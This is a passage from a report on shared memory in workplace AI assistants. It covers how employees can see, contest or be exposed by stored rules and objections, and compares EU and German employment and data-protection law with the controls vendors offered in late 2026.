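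The case for visible memory is mostly theoretical. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a company gains power over a customer when its AI can recall everything they have said to each other and the customer can't. They predict that visible records, deletion controls and preset retention periods would make customers feel less watched and less inclined to censor themselves. They have not tested these predictions, and an employee may have more to fear from a record than a customer does.

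The assistant can display a written instruction or a saved memory, but not a habit trained into the model's weights. If it inferred the approval from past orders, it can list the orders it retrieved. The list shows the buyer where the habit came from but gives her no single entry to correct. Making the memory visible to everyone could also expose colleagues' private remarks, and letting everyone edit it would let one person change the whole team's work.

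Personal exceptions let a member depart from the shared practice without changing it for anyone else. The tests of separate memories give them some support, at least for preferences such as date formats. Exceptions to a company procedure are harder to allow, because some procedures exist to keep any one person from spending money unchecked. A sensible default would let a buyer add a check on her own but require permission to remove one. The buyer with the suspicious supplier could then have her exception immediately, though the controller would have to do the extra work. Her exception should expire like any other rule, so that the store doesn't fill up with private habits nobody remembers choosing.

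### Objections and the people who make them

When a member wants the shared rule itself to change, the assistant could attach her objection to it. Anyone who retrieved "orders above $2,000 go to the controller" would also see that a buyer thinks the new software has made this step unnecessary. The assistant would no longer present the rule as if everyone agreed with it, and the rule's owner would have a specific claim to check.

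Raising an objection that nobody answers may be worse than raising none. The juniors whose objections an AI relayed felt more marginalized when their colleagues ignored the messages. So a named person should have to reply by a set date with a decision and a reason. Li and Zhao's approach would make this easier by stating exactly what the person has to judge. For example, "Has the controller stopped any order this year that the software would have let through?" is easier to answer specifically than "Please review the approval process."

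Having someone answer objections may still be too passive. In the sepsis task, a safety lead that could look for problems and fix them did better than a manager that waited for reports. If people behave similarly, the person who answers objections should also look for problems that nobody has reported.

Recording dissent puts the people who dissent at risk. A complaint over lunch is soon forgotten, but a dated entry with the buyer's name on it could turn up when her manager asks the assistant to help write her performance review. Li and Zhao warn that if people know this, they may withhold or soften the reports the organization most needs. The company might then see fewer objections each month and conclude that its rules had improved. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability".

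If only one buyer deals with a supplier, everyone will know who objected to the rule about that supplier, even if the objection is anonymous. The company could wait until three people had made the same objection before showing it to anyone, but that would hide an objection made by one person, who may be the only one to have noticed the problem. Anonymity also makes it harder for the company to ask the person who objected a follow-up question or tell them what it decided.

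Li and Zhao suggest asking who needs to know a person's identity, and whether to keep the original account separate from the general lesson, and learning records separate from disciplinary ones. One arrangement would put only the substance of the objection in the shared store and leave the name with someone outside the buyer's chain of command, who could relay questions and answers. The assistant would have no access to the names, so it couldn't retrieve them for a performance review. The company would also forbid managers from using objections in decisions about pay or promotion. This would take staff time and make it harder to deal with someone who files false complaints. No experiment in this report tests whether employees would trust this proposal.

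### Legal rights in December 2026

European law gives employees some of these protections, but usually for other purposes. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system at work. This duty has not started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems used in employment from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

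Many office assistants would fall outside the duty even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses in employment covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and evaluating workers, and assigning tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. An assistant that only routes orders to the controller probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but it probably would if it decided which buyer got each order based on how quickly the buyers had worked.

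Articles 15 to 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation give people in the EU the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, to correct errors and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. An objection stored under the buyer's name is personal data, so she can ask for a copy. Article 5 also restricts using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which the company collected it, so she could argue against the use of her objection in a performance review. But a rule such as "orders above $2,000 need approval" isn't normally information about her, so the regulation doesn't entitle her to correct it, though she can correct a record that wrongly says she agreed with it.

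German employees with an elected works council have more influence. Under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts have long applied this to software capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Section 90 requires employers to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and Section 80 entitles the council to an outside expert when it has to assess AI. The law doesn't require visible memory, a deadline for answering objections or a ban on using objections for discipline, but a council could use these powers to negotiate for all three.

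People who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, have the closest thing to a right to contest an assistant's decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported on December 2 that EU countries had reached the deadline for writing the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive includes rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. It does not cover the manufacturer's buyers, who are ordinary employees.

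A wider EU law may follow. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote on November 30 that European Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would propose a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to approve it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

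They also argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, so unions should be able to bargain over its design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. The results are encouraging, but three firms are too few to show how consultation would work elsewhere, and improving jobs doesn't necessarily improve routines.

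The laws in force mainly protect employees from harmful decisions about them and from misuse of their data. None gives an ordinary employee a right to have an outdated routine reviewed, to follow a different practice, or to get a reasoned answer when she objects to a rule the assistant has stored. An entrenched approval step that wastes everyone's time equally can therefore comply with all of these laws.

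### Controls in the products

The controls that vendors described in late 2026 go further than the law in some respects, because they also cover rules that contain no personal data. The table compares these controls with the legal rights of ordinary employees in the EU.

| What the employee wants | Legal right | Product control |
|---|---|---|
| To see a stored rule | Only if it contains her personal data | Anyone who can chat with an OpenAI shared agent can view its instructions |
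| To correct or delete it | Only for her personal data, with exceptions for erasure | Copilot users can delete their own saved memories; only the owner and invited editors can change an OpenAI shared agent's instructions |
| To stop the assistant learning from her messages | Depends on the company's legal grounds for using them | A Copilot user or an administrator can turn this off |
| To restore an earlier rule | None | Editors of an OpenAI shared agent can restore an earlier version of its instructions |
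| To get an answer to an objection | None for a rule like the approval | None of the controls above does this |

Most of this power belongs to administrators and editors. A buyer who isn't an editor has to persuade someone else to change the rule that sends her orders to the controller. When agents share a memory in a Slack channel, though, anyone's correction may change the rule for everybody.

A company can fill some of these gaps without waiting for new features. A shared agent's instructions are ordinary text, so the entry for the approval could include its owner, reason, review date and any open objections. Nakayashiki's results suggest that adding a date won't be enough. The company should also instruct the agent to check whether the reason still holds before sending another order to the controller, and test the agent on a few old orders to see whether it does so.
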